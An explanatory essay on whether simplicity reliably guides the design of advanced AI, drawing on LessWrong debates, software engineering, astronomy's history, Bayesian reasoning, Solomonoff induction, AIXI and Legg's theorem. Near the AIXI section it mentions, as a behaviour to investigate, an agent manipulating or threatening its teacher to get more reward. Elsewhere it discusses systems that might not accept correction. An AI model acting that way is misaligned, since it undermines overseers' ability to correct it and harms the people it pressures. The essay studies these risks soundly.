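# Whether Simplicity Is a Reliable Design Criterion for Advanced AI

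## The question and the meanings of simplicity

Using simplicity as a design criterion for artificial intelligence (AI) means assuming that the simpler of two proposed systems is more likely to work well and be safe. A design criterion is a property people use to choose between designs before they know which one works. Scientists similarly use simplicity to choose between theories that fit the same observations, a habit philosophers call Occam's razor, and software engineers warn against programs with more parts than the job needs. The choice matters more for advanced AI, meaning systems that match or exceed people across most intellectual work, because builders might discover a serious fault only after they can no longer correct it. Some researchers hold that an overcomplicated design shows that its designers have not understood the problem. Others answer that a correct design may have to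 be complex, or that "simple" often means only "familiar to people".

### An exchange on LessWrong

The disagreement surfaced in a short exchange on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and AI, under Tobias Baumann's *Why I expect successful (narrow) alignment*, posted on 29 December 2018 (GreaterWrong, 2018). Baumann, who works on preventing suffering on a very large scale, estimated a 90% chance or so that advanced AI systems will behave broadly as their human operators intend, which he lowered to about 80% because some thoughtful people disagreed with him. He expected AI to arrive gradually and in many separate systems, so that engineers could fix faults as they appeared. He also expected the problem to attract money and talent once it looked serious, and he thought some existing proposals were promising. He added that a problem can be hard even if it is likely to be solved.

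In the comments on Baumann's post, one participant criticised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that at the time worked mainly on the mathematical theory of safe AI. The critic wrote that MIRI was heavily committed to the belief that AI safety is a hard problem with a difficult solution, and so would have trouble seeing how a simple solution might work. The critic considered this a loss because simple solutions tend to be the most reliable and robust, and people who assume that a simple solution exists are much more likely to find one.

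A defender of MIRI replied that this was wrong. As the defender understood it, MIRI was looking for solutions that are simple in the way quantum mechanics and general relativity are, and thought that even asking the right questions was hard. The defender said MIRI might be biased against easy solutions but in favour of simple ones.

The critic did not accept the comparison with physics. Physicists moved beyond Newton's mechanics because they had collected data that it failed to predict. The critic argued that someone who rejects a simple proposal for safe AI should likewise demonstrate a precise failure, by writing code for a toy agent that clearly misbehaves in a toy environment. In the critic's view, people who add complexity without knowing what is wrong with the simple version will probably add the wrong kind, and would do better to rethink their abstractions.

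The claim that simple solutions are more reliable is separate from the claim that assuming a simple solution exists helps people find one. The second claim is about research habits, and it could be true even if simple and complicated solutions failed equally often. Neither commenter gave evidence for the first claim, and MIRI's defender did not dispute it. The commenters disagreed about whether a person who looks for a simple solution must also expect an easy one.

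### Simple, easy, short, familiar and understandable

"Easy" describes the effort of finding or building something, and a simple result can take great effort to find. Einstein's field equation for general relativity fits on one line, but he needed about eight years, from 1907 to 1915, to arrive at it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, later gave an example from machine learning in *AGI Ruin* (2022). Each unit in a neural network passes its input through an activation function. For decades most networks used the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that maps any input to a value between 0 and 1. Most researchers later moved to the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns the larger of its input and zero. During training, an error signal travels backwards through the layers, and each layer multiplies it by the slope of its activation function and by the strengths of its connections. The slope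 of the sigmoid never exceeds one quarter, so ten layers of sigmoids shrink the signal by a factor of at least 4¹⁰, about a million, leaving aside the connection strengths. The slope of a ReLU is exactly 1 wherever its input is positive, so there the activation function does not shrink the signal.

Yudkowsky argued that simple, robust solutions to AI safety may well exist, but that researchers lack the textbook from the future that lists them and will make their first critical attempt with the equivalent of sigmoids. MIRI's defender had said something close to this four years earlier. Kunihiko Fukushima published a vision network that used the rectifier in 1969, some forty years before the field adopted it, so the history is a little odder than Yudkowsky's account. A researcher who had chosen between the sigmoid and the rectifier on simplicity alone would have chosen well, but one example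 picked with hindsight cannot show how often that happens.

A description is "short" if it uses few symbols, but the count depends on what the symbols stand for. In suitable units, Einstein's equation is G = 8πT. The letter G abbreviates a long expression in the curvature of spacetime, and writing everything out gives ten coupled differential equations. Whether the equation is "familiar" depends on the reader's experience, so someone who has worked with tensors for years finds it simple and a newcomer does not.

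Something is understandable if a person can explain what it does and predict what it will do next. Complexity often makes this harder. According to Conjecture's *Tradeoffs in complexity, abstraction, and generality* (2022), extra detail lets a model cover more phenomena and also makes it harder to understand, which can make it harder to intervene on. But short things are not always understandable. For example, one rule is to start with any positive whole number, halve it if it is even, triple it and add one if it is odd, and repeat. A child can apply this rule, but mathematicians worked for more than eighty years without proving that every starting number eventually reaches 1.

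### What in an AI system can be simple

The commenters spoke of simple "solutions" without fixing what was to be simple. An AI project has at least four things in it that can be simple or complex independently of one another:

- The learning algorithm is the procedure, written by people, that turns data into a trained system.
- The trained system is what the learning algorithm produces, including all the numbers it has learned.
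- The goal is whatever the developers train or instruct the system to bring about.
- The safety argument is the chain of assumptions and reasoning that people offer to show that the system will behave acceptably.

In a language model, the learning algorithm and the trained system can differ widely. Around the start of 2023, Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, published nanoGPT, a program for training small language models. About 300 lines of code define the network and about 300 more train it. The program cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), has the network predict each next token, compares the prediction with the actual token, and slightly adjusts every number in the network in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats these steps many thousands of times.

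A trained system at full scale is far larger than the code used to train it. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about a trillion learned numbers, and Moonshot trained it on some 15.5 trillion tokens. At one byte per number, the trained system fills a terabyte, tens of millions of times the size of nanoGPT's code. A commercial developer needs far more than nanoGPT's 600 lines, because it also writes software to spread the work over thousands of chips, filter the data, and train the model further on instructions and tasks. But even a million lines of such software would come to perhaps 40 megabytes, and the trained system would still be some 25,000 times larger.

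Another participant in the same thread drew a similar distinction between "math first" AI, which people understand before they build it, and "code first" AI, which people build and then watch to see what it does. The commenter put most deep neural networks in the code-first class and thought that a superintelligent system of that kind would almost certainly end in disaster. The distinction explains how two people can look at the same language model and disagree about whether it is simple. A competent programmer can read and follow all of nanoGPT's code in an afternoon, but nobody can read a trillion parameters.

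Baumann sketched a design that introduces the goal and the safety argument, though he offered it only as an illustration and said he did not recommend it. In this design, a large neural network reads a detailed description of an outcome and estimates how much the human overseer would approve of it, and a second system acts to maximize that estimate. MIRI's critic had a similar design in mind, which was to train an accurate model of people's preferences and of corrigibility (a system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown by its operators) and then connect that model to an agent.

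The idea takes two sentences to state, and its learning algorithm might be hardly longer than nanoGPT. The goal is more complex, because the network would have to learn a great deal about what people care about. The commenter who distinguished math-first from code-first AI held that human morals are complex in the formal sense of containing much information. The safety argument is more demanding still. It must give reasons to think that the network's estimates stay accurate for outcomes unlike any in its training data, and show that an agent searching for high estimates will not settle on outcomes that the network wrongly rates highly. Baumann replied that even a flawed picture of human wishes would include the fact that people do not want to be manipulated or locked into a mistake, so the system would keep consulting its overseer and the flaws would come to light. That may be right, but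 it is another premise that needs defending. Someone who calls this design simple does not necessarily disagree with someone who calls it dangerously incomplete, because one may mean the learning algorithm and the other the safety argument.

### Two ways to describe complexity

Mathematicians have an exact measure of complexity for anything a computer can store. An object's Kolmogorov complexity, named after the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, is the length of the shortest program that produces the object. This length depends partly on the programming language, or reference machine, used.

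The 16-character Python command `print("0"*10**6)` produces a string of a million zeros. If someone instead tosses a fair coin a million times and writes 1 for heads and 0 for tails, almost certainly no program much shorter than the resulting string will produce it, and the best one can do is store the string inside the program, which takes about 125,000 bytes.

A counting argument shows why. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ programs shorter than n − k bits, and each program produces at most one string. So fewer than 1 in 2ᵏ of these strings can be compressed by more than k bits. For k = 20, that is fewer than one in a million.

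An object can look complicated and still have low Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that a short program can generate it. The first million digits of π look like a series of coin tosses, but a few lines of code generate them all. The shortest program for a trained system is, give or take a small constant, at most as long as the training program, the training data and a record of any random choices combined, because a computer with all of these could rerun the training. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned Go by playing against itself, given the rules but no human games. Its network held tens of millions of numbers, but a short program could in principle regenerate them, so its Kolmogorov complexity is low even though no one can read the network. For Kimi K2, this limit is almost uninformative, because the training text takes up more space than the trained system.

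Kolmogorov complexity is a property of a finished object, but an engineer usually wants to know how much complexity the problem demands. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, distinguished essential from accidental complexity in his essay "No Silver Bullet" (1986), borrowing the terms essence and accident from Aristotle. Essential complexity is what the problem forces on any correct solution. Accidental complexity comes from how a solution was built, and a better solution would lack it. A program that calculates income tax must contain the tax bands and the exemptions, however good the programmer. If it also keeps a second copy of the tax table in a different format, and code to reconcile the two, the extra copy and the reconciling code are accidental complexity.

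Brooks thought that most of what remained hard about software was essential. High-level programming languages had already removed much of the accidental difficulty, and removing the rest could not make programmers ten times as productive unless it still took up more than nine tenths of all their effort. His contrast between programming and physics bears directly on the LessWrong exchange. Physicists study very complicated things, but they expect to find unifying principles underneath. Programmers have no such assurance, in Brooks's view, because much of the complexity they face is arbitrary, the work of many people and institutions who never had to agree with one another. The hope of a solution as simple as general relativity therefore assumes that the problem of safe AI is more like physics than like programming. It may be partly like each, since the principles of learning might be few and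 general while the wishes of the people the system serves are not.

One could combine the two ideas by defining a problem's essential complexity as the length of the shortest program that solves it, and any extra length as accidental complexity. Brooks gave no such definition, and it would be of little help to someone choosing a design today. Finding the shortest correct program requires being able to recognise a correct program, and nobody can yet do that for a new kind of AI.

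### What a reliable criterion must do

A simplicity criterion has to compare designs that aim at the same job. Otherwise an empty program would always win, since no program is shorter. A design can be simple because its author found a better way to do the job or because the author left out something the job needs, and the two cases may look alike at the time of choosing.

Simplicity is a reliable criterion for choosing between designs for the same job if it meets two conditions. First, the simpler of two designs must be the better one more than half the time. Meeting this low bar would justify trying the simpler design first, but would not by itself justify trusting it with anything dangerous. Second, the record must compare the designs as they stood when the choice was made. Engineers tend to simplify a design after it has succeeded, once they know which parts they can remove, so a survey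 of finished successes will make simplicity look like a cause of success when it was partly a result.

The other condition is that the criterion must work for a reason that will still hold for systems not yet built. In 1638 Galileo explained why a builder cannot make a large structure safe by copying the proportions of a small one. If every dimension doubles, the weight grows eightfold, but the cross-section of each beam, and so its strength, grows only fourfold. A builder who had always copied proportions successfully at about the same size would have had no warning that the method fails at larger sizes. Simplicity might have a similar record in AI. If simple designs won because they were the ones that could make use of faster computers, their record is evidence about performance, but rather weak evidence about whether a more capable system will accept correction.

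## The argument that needless complexity reveals a misunderstood problem

People can distrust overcomplicated designs without thinking that simplicity is better in itself, because complexity can be a symptom of a misunderstood problem. When designers use the wrong concepts, their general rule gives wrong answers in some cases, and they add a special rule for each. With the right concepts, the general rule would cover these cases too. So if a design keeps acquiring special cases, its designers probably have the wrong concepts.

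The strength of the conclusion depends on how often the right concepts remove special cases. If they always did, one special case that nobody could remove would prove the concepts wrong. If they only usually do, special cases are evidence of a misunderstanding, and one can estimate how strong that evidence is.

### A program with the wrong abstractions

MIRI's critic on LessWrong gave a programmer's version of the argument. Someone who starts a program with badly chosen abstractions may get halfway through and conclude that the problem is very hard, when other abstractions would make it much easier. The critic advised programmers to rethink their abstractions whenever things get complicated, and to stay somewhat alert to alternatives the rest of the time. A programmer who accepts that the problem is hard may stop looking for better abstractions and grow attached to the ones causing the difficulty.

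Suppose a programmer wants the number of days between two dates and handles day, month and year separately. From 27 February to 3 March the day number goes down, so the program has to borrow a month. Months differ in length, and February's length depends on the year, so the answer is four days in 2023 and five in 2024. Dates in different years need further rules. Astronomers avoid this by numbering days consecutively from a fixed day in the distant past. Finding the difference between two dates then takes a single subtraction, with no rules for borrowing.

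The calendar is still irregular, so to convert each date into a day number, the program needs the lengths of the months and the rule that a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. In Brooks's terms, the borrowing rules were accidental complexity and the leap-year rule is essential. If a programmer kept rethinking the abstractions until the leap-year rule was gone too, the program would give wrong answers.

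### Planetary orbits

The usual example from science is the replacement of Ptolemy's astronomy by Kepler's, although the history fits the argument less neatly than the popular version does. In the second century, Ptolemy placed the Earth at rest near the centre of the planets' motions. Seen from the Earth, a planet usually drifts eastward against the stars but sometimes stops and moves backwards for weeks or months. Ptolemy reproduced this by having the planet move around a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre moves around a large circle, the deferent. He set the Earth a little to one side of the deferent's centre. At the same distance on the other side, he placed a point called the equant, from which the epicycle's centre appears to move at a constant rate.

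In Ptolemy's models of all five planets, one of the motions matches the Sun's yearly motion, and he had no explanation for this. Copernicus explained it in 1543. The Earth travels around the Sun once a year, and astronomers had been building that motion into each planet's model separately. The Earth's motion explained all five matches, and it also determined the relative sizes of the orbits, which Ptolemy's models had left open.

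Copernicus did much less to simplify the machinery. He believed that the heavens move only in uniform circles. The equant broke that rule, so he replaced it with extra small circles, adding complexity to keep one simple principle. He counted 34 circles in an early sketch of his system. His predictions were about as inaccurate as Ptolemy's, and either system could misplace Mars by several degrees.

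In 1609 Kepler replaced the circles with an ellipse that has the Sun at one focus, and stated that the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. He no longer needed epicycles or an equant. An ellipse is more complicated than a circle, because it has an elongation as well as a size, but the theory as a whole became simpler.

A small, exact discrepancy led Kepler to give up the circle. He had first tried to fit Mars with a circle and an equant, with the Sun taking the Earth's place in the model. Let e be the Sun's distance from the centre as a fraction of the circle's radius, and let M be an angle that grows at a constant rate from the planet's closest approach to the Sun. If one ignores terms in e³ and smaller, the planet as seen from the Sun runs ahead of M by

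- 2e sin M + e² sin 2M for the circle with an equant, and
- 2e sin M + (5/4)e² sin 2M for the ellipse.

The angles predicted by the circular and elliptical models differ by at most e²/4 radians, where e is the orbit's eccentricity. For Mars, e is about 0.093, so the gap is about 7.5 arcminutes, a quarter of the Moon's apparent width. Kepler found errors of up to 8 arcminutes when he compared his circular model with Tycho Brahe's observations. He trusted Brahe's measurements and abandoned the circular orbit.

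The historian Owen Gingerich recomputed the Alfonsine Tables, which European astronomers used from the late Middle Ages, and found essentially Ptolemy's scheme with one epicycle per planet. This contradicts the popular story that medieval astronomers kept adding epicycles until the system collapsed. Astronomers therefore held the wrong concepts for some fourteen centuries without accumulating the special cases that should have revealed the mistake.

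The right concepts can also lead to great complexity. Newton explained Kepler's ellipses with one law of gravitation, but under that law the planets also pull on one another, and modern formulas for their positions contain thousands of periodic terms. Each term is mathematically similar to an epicycle, but none of them is evidence of a mistake. The same kind of patch can also be right in one case and wrong in another. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers proposed an unseen planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury's orbit turned by 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicted, they proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan. Nobody found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained the discrepancy with general relativity.

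### How much a complex design should change one's mind

Bayes' rule gives how much evidence should change a belief. The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Suppose there is a 0.7 chance that the designers of an AI system have misunderstood the problem. Suppose also that the chance of a complex design is 0.9 if they have misunderstood it and 0.1 if they have understood it. The chance of a misunderstanding and a complex design is then 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, and the chance of understanding and a complex design is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. After seeing a complex design, one should raise the chance of a misunderstanding from 0.7 to 0.63/(0.63 + 0.03), or about 0.95.

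If an understood problem has a 0.6 chance of yielding a complex design, the second product becomes 0.18, and the probability that a complex design comes from a misunderstood problem falls to 0.63/0.81, or about 0.78. The table extends the calculation and adds the case where the design is simple.

| Chance that an understood problem yields a complex design | Chance of misunderstanding after seeing a complex design | Chance of misunderstanding after seeing a simple design |
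|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

In the last row, the observer learns nothing from the design's complexity. The left-hand column shows how strongly someone already believes that the correct design is simple, which is the question in dispute. A person who expects safe AI to resemble general relativity will choose a number near the top, and a person who expects it to resemble a tax program will choose one near the bottom. Both can reason correctly about the same sprawling design and still disagree. Calling the complexity "needless" does not help, because one must already have a simpler design that does the job to know this, and then one can compare the two designs directly.

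The 0.9 probability that a misunderstood problem leads to a complex design is also open to doubt, since Ptolemy's followers kept a fairly compact system. If misunderstanding led to a complex design with probability 0.5 and understanding did with probability 0.6, finding a complex design would slightly lower the probability of misunderstanding, from 0.70 to 0.66.

Growth in the number of special cases is better evidence of a misunderstood problem than the total. A tax program acquires many rules while its programmer works through the law, but after that a new taxpayer seldom requires another rule, whereas a program with the wrong abstractions keeps needing patches. Suppose, again for illustration, that a new test requires a new special case half the time if the designers have misunderstood the problem and a tenth of the time if they have understood it. If the tests are independent, three new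 special cases in a row are 5³ = 125 times as likely if the designers have misunderstood the problem. Someone who had put the probability of misunderstanding at only 0.3 would then raise it to 0.98. Gathering this evidence requires new tests whose results people can judge, and the builders of advanced AI may have no such tests for some failures.

### Simple answers that turned out to be incomplete

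Misunderstanding a problem can also make a design too simple, and a neat wrong answer may inspire more confidence than a messy one. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who works on decision theory, raised this worry on LessWrong in *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* (2013). (FAI stands for "friendly AI", an older name for AI that serves human interests.) Dai doubted that a small team could safely rely on its own solutions to the philosophical problems involved in building such a system. He noted that philosophers have taken many steps in the right direction but have settled almost no major problems.

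A commenter objected that solved problems leave philosophy and become sciences, so philosophy's record looks worse than it is. Dai replied that the problems that left were generally those whose solutions people could verify by checking a proof or running an experiment. He did not think the philosophical problems of safe AI were among them.

Yudkowsky suggested in the same discussion that the real answers to hard philosophical problems should fit on a page or less once the confusion is gone. He thought these problems are hard in a different way from predicting a protein's structure. His view is close to the argument from special cases, because it treats a long, tangled debate as a sign that the participants have the wrong concepts.

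Dai replied that a short answer can be very hard to find. For example, the answer to whether P equals NP is just yes or no, but computer scientists still do not know it. The question is roughly whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. If the answer must include its justification, Dai doubted that a page would be enough. He also thought that nobody knows how to justify a philosophical answer as conclusively as a proof justifies a theorem. People can only gain confidence slowly, by looking for faults and better alternatives and failing to find them.

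Dai feared that Yudkowsky would solve the problems incorrectly but believe his solutions were correct, not that MIRI would fail and waste its donors' money. His examples included Bayesian decision theory and Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that gives more weight to explanations with shorter programs. Dai wrote that the people who devised these theories missed problems that others found later.

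Bayesian decision theory can be stated in one sentence: an agent should choose the action with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. This rule has a gap when an agent has an exact copy. Suppose the two must each choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if neither does, each gets 1. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. An agent that treats the copy's choice as fixed will refuse, because it gets 5 instead of 3 if the copy cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the copy doesn't. But two copies of one program in the same situation make the same choice, so both refuse and get 1 each when they could have had 3. The rule does not specify whether the agent should treat the copy's choice as fixed, and philosophers still disagree about it.

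Other philosophers' failures did not worry Yudkowsky much, because their ways of thinking seemed completely unlike his own. He said he would be more nervous if Gary Drescher, who had reached the same view of free will, had spent decades on one of MIRI's open problems without success. This answer does little to counter Dai's examples, Bayesian decision theory and Solomonoff induction. They are short, exact and mathematical, which is the kind of answer Yudkowsky hoped to find. Both are still useful, but they show that a compact theory can capture something important and still leave out a case that an advanced AI would meet.

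### When to add complexity

Yudkowsky's *Say Not "Complexity"* (2007) addresses a different mistake, using complexity to explain how something works. Yudkowsky recounts asking a student, Marcello, how an AI might work out for itself how to solve a Rubik's Cube. The AI would have to invent the idea of a macro, a sequence of turns with a known effect, usable as a single step. Marcello began to answer that the AI would need complexity to do one thing and complexity to do another, and Yudkowsky told him not to say "complexity".

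Yudkowsky objected that the word "complexity" does not concentrate probability on particular outcomes. A good explanation implies that some outcomes are more likely than others, so observers can check it. "The AI has enough complexity to invent macros" does not predict which macros the AI will invent, how long it will take, or which changes would stop it. Yudkowsky and Marcello later worked together for a year and adopted the habit of saying "magic" whenever they reached a step they did not understand, to remind themselves that they still had work to do.

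Yudkowsky accepts in the essay that an algorithm may need some complexity, and he considers it legitimate to try to simplify a design. But the word "simplicity" can hide a gap just as "complexity" can. Someone who says that the right abstraction will remove the difficulty, without naming the abstraction, has explained no more than Marcello had. Similarly, the design that MIRI's critic proposed is short partly because the word "accurate" stands in for a step that nobody yet knows how to carry out.

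The critic would again ask the objector for a precise failure in a toy agent. Kepler's work on Mars supports this demand. He could tell from the 8-arcminute error that the circle was wrong and roughly where, so the ellipse added the right sort of complexity. If he had merely felt that circles were too simple, he could have added more of them, and with enough circles an astronomer can imitate almost any path.

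The demand works less well for failures that appear only in highly capable systems. In 2021 Yudkowsky commented on a draft by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, about methods that help less capable people train an AI to a standard that more capable people can check. He listed conditions that might hold in such an experiment but fail later. For example, the AI might be too weak to model human psychology in detail, or it might not yet be changing the situations in which it operates. A toy agent would meet the same conditions, so its good behaviour would be weak evidence about a system that did not meet them.

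A proposer and an objector may therefore both lack a decisive test. The critic's rule then favours the simple proposal until someone shows that the proposal fails. That is sensible for a research programme but risky for a system that its operators cannot switch off. Security engineers, by contrast, prefer small designs because reviewers can examine every part of them.

### A simple solution that people may not find in time

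Cotra's draft proposed that researchers practise on existing language models, for instance by getting GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, to give the best health advice it could when it had more health information than its human trainers did. She was unsure whether safe AI had a "one shot" solution, meaning one fairly clean algorithm that would work at every scale. She thought this practical work would help people discover such a solution sooner if it existed.

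Yudkowsky replied that such a solution was not possible "for us", although a textbook from the future might contain one. His reason, which he repeated a year later in *AGI Ruin*, was that researchers had needed decades to move from sigmoids to ReLUs. He also estimated there that people with the textbook could probably build an aligned superintelligence, one that does what its builders intend, in six months. He therefore strongly believes that simple solutions exist, but doubts that anyone will have them in time.

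One commenter disagreed about the timing, arguing that an insight such as the ReLU has a small chance of turning up at any moment, so it could arrive on the first day even if the average wait is decades. The commenter put the chance of success at 10 to 20% if the average wait is decades and only years remain. That estimate is consistent with the simplest model of random arrivals, in which the chance of finding an insight within t years is 1 − e^(−t/T), where T is the average wait. With an average wait of 30 years and 5 years available, the chance is about 15.4%.

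Another commenter answered that a clean algorithm would probably need several insights, and that researchers usually find these before they strip away the unnecessary ideas around them, which takes further insights. If three independent insights each take 30 years on average and different groups look for them at the same time, the chance of having all three within 5 years is 0.154³, or about 0.4%, compared with 15.4% for a single insight. If researchers must find each insight before they can look for the next, the chance is below 0.1%. The first commenter conceded the point, and Evan Hubinger, then a researcher at MIRI, also sided with Yudkowsky. These estimates are uncertain because nobody knows how many insights are missing, and more researchers or better tools could shorten the wait.

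One such tool might be AI itself. In a later LessWrong discussion, collected under *All of Eliezer Yudkowsky's Comments + Replies*, Yudkowsky considered a plan to hand the research to an AI playing the part of a trustworthy thinker. He agreed that people with the textbook could build such an AI, but said that by then they would not need it.

The ReLU may also be a misleading guide to how long we would wait for a simple solution, because Fukushima had already published it in 1969. Much of the delay was in recognising its value, which researchers eventually did by training networks with both functions and comparing the results. Testing a proposed solution to AI safety this way could be dangerous or impossible, so a simple solution might go unrecognised in the literature among simple proposals that do not work.

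The point about stripping away unnecessary ideas also weakens the argument from special cases. If researchers usually reach the main insight first and simplify afterwards, their early designs will often be complicated even when they understand the problem. Anyone judging those designs should then use one of the lower rows of the table, where complexity is weak evidence of a misunderstanding.

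## Mathematical results on how simple a powerful learner can be

A proof about the shortest possible learner would be better evidence than how simple early designs look. Mathematicians have proved several such results, mostly about predicting the next bit in a sequence of 0s and 1s. This task is broad because computers can store text, pictures and measurements as bits. The ideal predictor can be defined in one line, but no computer can run it, and the predictors that computers can run have limits that the ideal one does not.

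### Solomonoff induction

Ray Solomonoff, who attended the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that founded the field of AI, published a general theory of prediction in 1964. His method keeps every program that could have produced the data so far and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of its length. In the notation of Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, the weight of a string x is

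M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|),

where |p| is the length of a program p in bits, and the sum runs over all programs whose output begins with x. Equivalently, M(x) is the chance that a computer prints something beginning with x when coin tosses determine each bit of its program. To find the probability that a 1 comes next, one divides the weight of x followed by a 1 by the weight of x.

Suppose the data so far are 0101010101 and, for illustration, only two programs produce them. A 10-bit program repeats 01 forever, and a 15-bit program prints 01 five times and then only 1s. Their weights are 2⁻¹⁰ and 2⁻¹⁵, a ratio of 32 to 1, so the method predicts a 0 with probability 32/33, or about 97%. If a 1 appears instead, the shorter program no longer fits the data and the longer one gets all the weight. Simplicity determines only a program's starting weight, and the method keeps a longer program as long as it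 fits the data.

Solomonoff induction works on data from any computable process, including a random process whose probabilities a program can calculate. According to *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), its predictions rapidly converge to the true probabilities. Even a predictor that knew the true process would make some errors on random data. Leike and Hutter report that if such a predictor makes E errors, Solomonoff induction makes at most E plus a term that grows like √E.

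The preference for short programs is an assumption. If every sequence were equally likely, no method could beat guessing, because a 0 would follow each string exactly as often as a 1. The "no free lunch" theorems generalise this by showing that all learners do equally well when their results are averaged evenly over all problems of a certain type. People often cite these theorems to argue that a general-purpose learner cannot exist. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) explains that Solomonoff's results do not contradict the theorems, because Solomonoff induction gives more weight to problems with structure instead of treating all problems as equally likely. The mathematics therefore shows how well one can predict a world that has a pattern a program can express, but it does not prove that the world is simple.

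No computer can calculate M(x) exactly. Doing so would require knowing which programs will ever print x, and a program that has printed nothing after a billion steps might still print x later. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell whether a program will ever finish, and the same difficulty arises here. A computer can run all programs for longer and longer and add the weight of each one that has printed x, so that its estimate rises towards the right value. Leike and Hutter call a quantity "limit computable" if a program can approach it in this way. Solomonoff's predictions are limit computable, but nobody can tell how far off the current estimate is.

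### AIXI

Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, extended Solomonoff's theory from prediction to action in 2000 and named the resulting agent AIXI. The agent and its environment take turns. In each cycle the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the agent's choice in one line:

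`aₖ = argmax{aₖ} Σ{oₖrₖ} … max{aₘ} Σ{oₘrₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) Σ{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q))`

The braces after an operator show what it ranges over.

- k is the current cycle and m is the last cycle of the agent's life.
- aₖ, oₖ and rₖ are the action, observation and reward in cycle k.
- argmax picks the action for which everything to its right has the highest value, and max gives that highest value.
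- Σ adds up a quantity over all the possibilities in its braces. Max and Σ alternate because the agent will choose each later action after it has seen the results of the earlier ones.
- rₖ + … + rₘ is the total reward from now until the end.
- q is a program that might describe the environment, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits.
- U is the reference machine, the computer that runs q. The condition U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ selects the programs that respond to the agent's actions with exactly those observations and rewards.
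- 2^(−ℓ(q)) is the weight of q, as in Solomonoff induction.

Suppose one cycle remains and only two programs fit the agent's experience, one of 10 bits and one of 12. The shorter program has four times the weight of the longer one, so the agent gives it a probability of 0.8. Pressing the left button gives a reward of 1 only if the shorter program is right, and pressing the right button gives a reward of 3 only if the longer program is right. The expected rewards are 0.8 and 0.6, so the agent presses the left button. If the right button's reward were 5 instead of 3, its expected reward would be 1.0, and the agent would press it, acting on the less simple hypothesis because the possible reward was larger.

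Hutter argued that intelligence might well have such a short description, as other complex things do. Repeatedly replacing a number z with z² + c generates endlessly intricate fractals, and the complexity of chemistry comes from compact physical laws. He expected a model of human intelligence to be messy, but thought that ideal rational behaviour could be simple, with abilities such as reasoning emerging from the formula. He said that most of these claims about AIXI's abilities still needed proof.

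AIXI is optimal only on average. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that no other agent achieves a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with simpler environments given more weight. In any single environment, another agent may do better.

The formula is also short because it leaves things out. It places no limit on computation. In 2012 Hutter described AIXI's actions as limit computable, but Leike and Hutter later proved that the usual version with an unlimited future is not. One reason is that two actions can have exactly equal value, and the agent might switch between them forever as its estimates improve. A modified agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best is limit computable. AIXI also cannot consider itself as part of its environment, because it considers only computable hypotheses and is not itself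 computable. Genewein and colleagues report that recent work has begun to address this gap. The formula also takes the reward as a given number. Hutter listed manipulating or threatening a teacher to get more reward among the behaviours to investigate before such an agent was released.

### Legg's theorem

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Shane Legg (2006) proved that no program that computers can run is both as elegant and as general as Solomonoff's theory.

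In Legg's definition, a predictor is a program that takes any finite string of bits and returns a guess at the next bit. It learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many wrong guesses, even if nobody can tell when it has made the last one. Legg allowed the predictor unlimited time, memory and data. Let K(p) be the length of the shortest program that makes the same guesses as the predictor p. Legg proved that if p learns every infinite sequence of Kolmogorov complexity at most n, then K(p) > n − c, where c is a constant that does not depend on n or p.

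The proof builds a sequence that p always gets wrong:

1. Run p with no data and let the first bit of ω be the opposite of its guess. Give p that bit, let the second bit be the opposite of the new guess, and continue forever.
2. A program can print ω by running p and reversing each guess. It needs only the shortest program for p and a fixed piece of extra code of c bits, so K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c.
3. If p learns every sequence of complexity at most n, then ω is not one of them, so K(ω) > n.
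4. Therefore K(p) + c > n, which gives K(p) > n − c.

For example, a predictor could guess whichever bit has been more common so far, and guess 0 on a tie.

| Bits so far | Guess | Next bit of ω |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 (tie) | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |
| 1010 | 0 (tie) | 1 |

The majority rule is wrong at every step on 101010…, a sequence a child would continue correctly. A rule that starts by guessing 0 and then always guesses the opposite of the last bit gets everything after the first bit right. But this rule is wrong at every step on 111111…, which the majority rule predicts correctly after the first bit.

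A combined predictor could follow whichever of the two rules has made fewer mistakes so far, and the majority rule when they are tied. It learns both 101010… and 111111…, but its program is longer. Legg's construction then produces 100 followed by 111000 repeated forever, and the combined predictor gets every bit wrong. A programmer could add a rule for this sequence too, but the longer program would fail on yet another sequence.

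Predicting with probabilities instead of definite guesses does not help, because Legg has the sequence always continue with the bit that the predictor considers less likely. The predictor therefore does no better than a coin toss.

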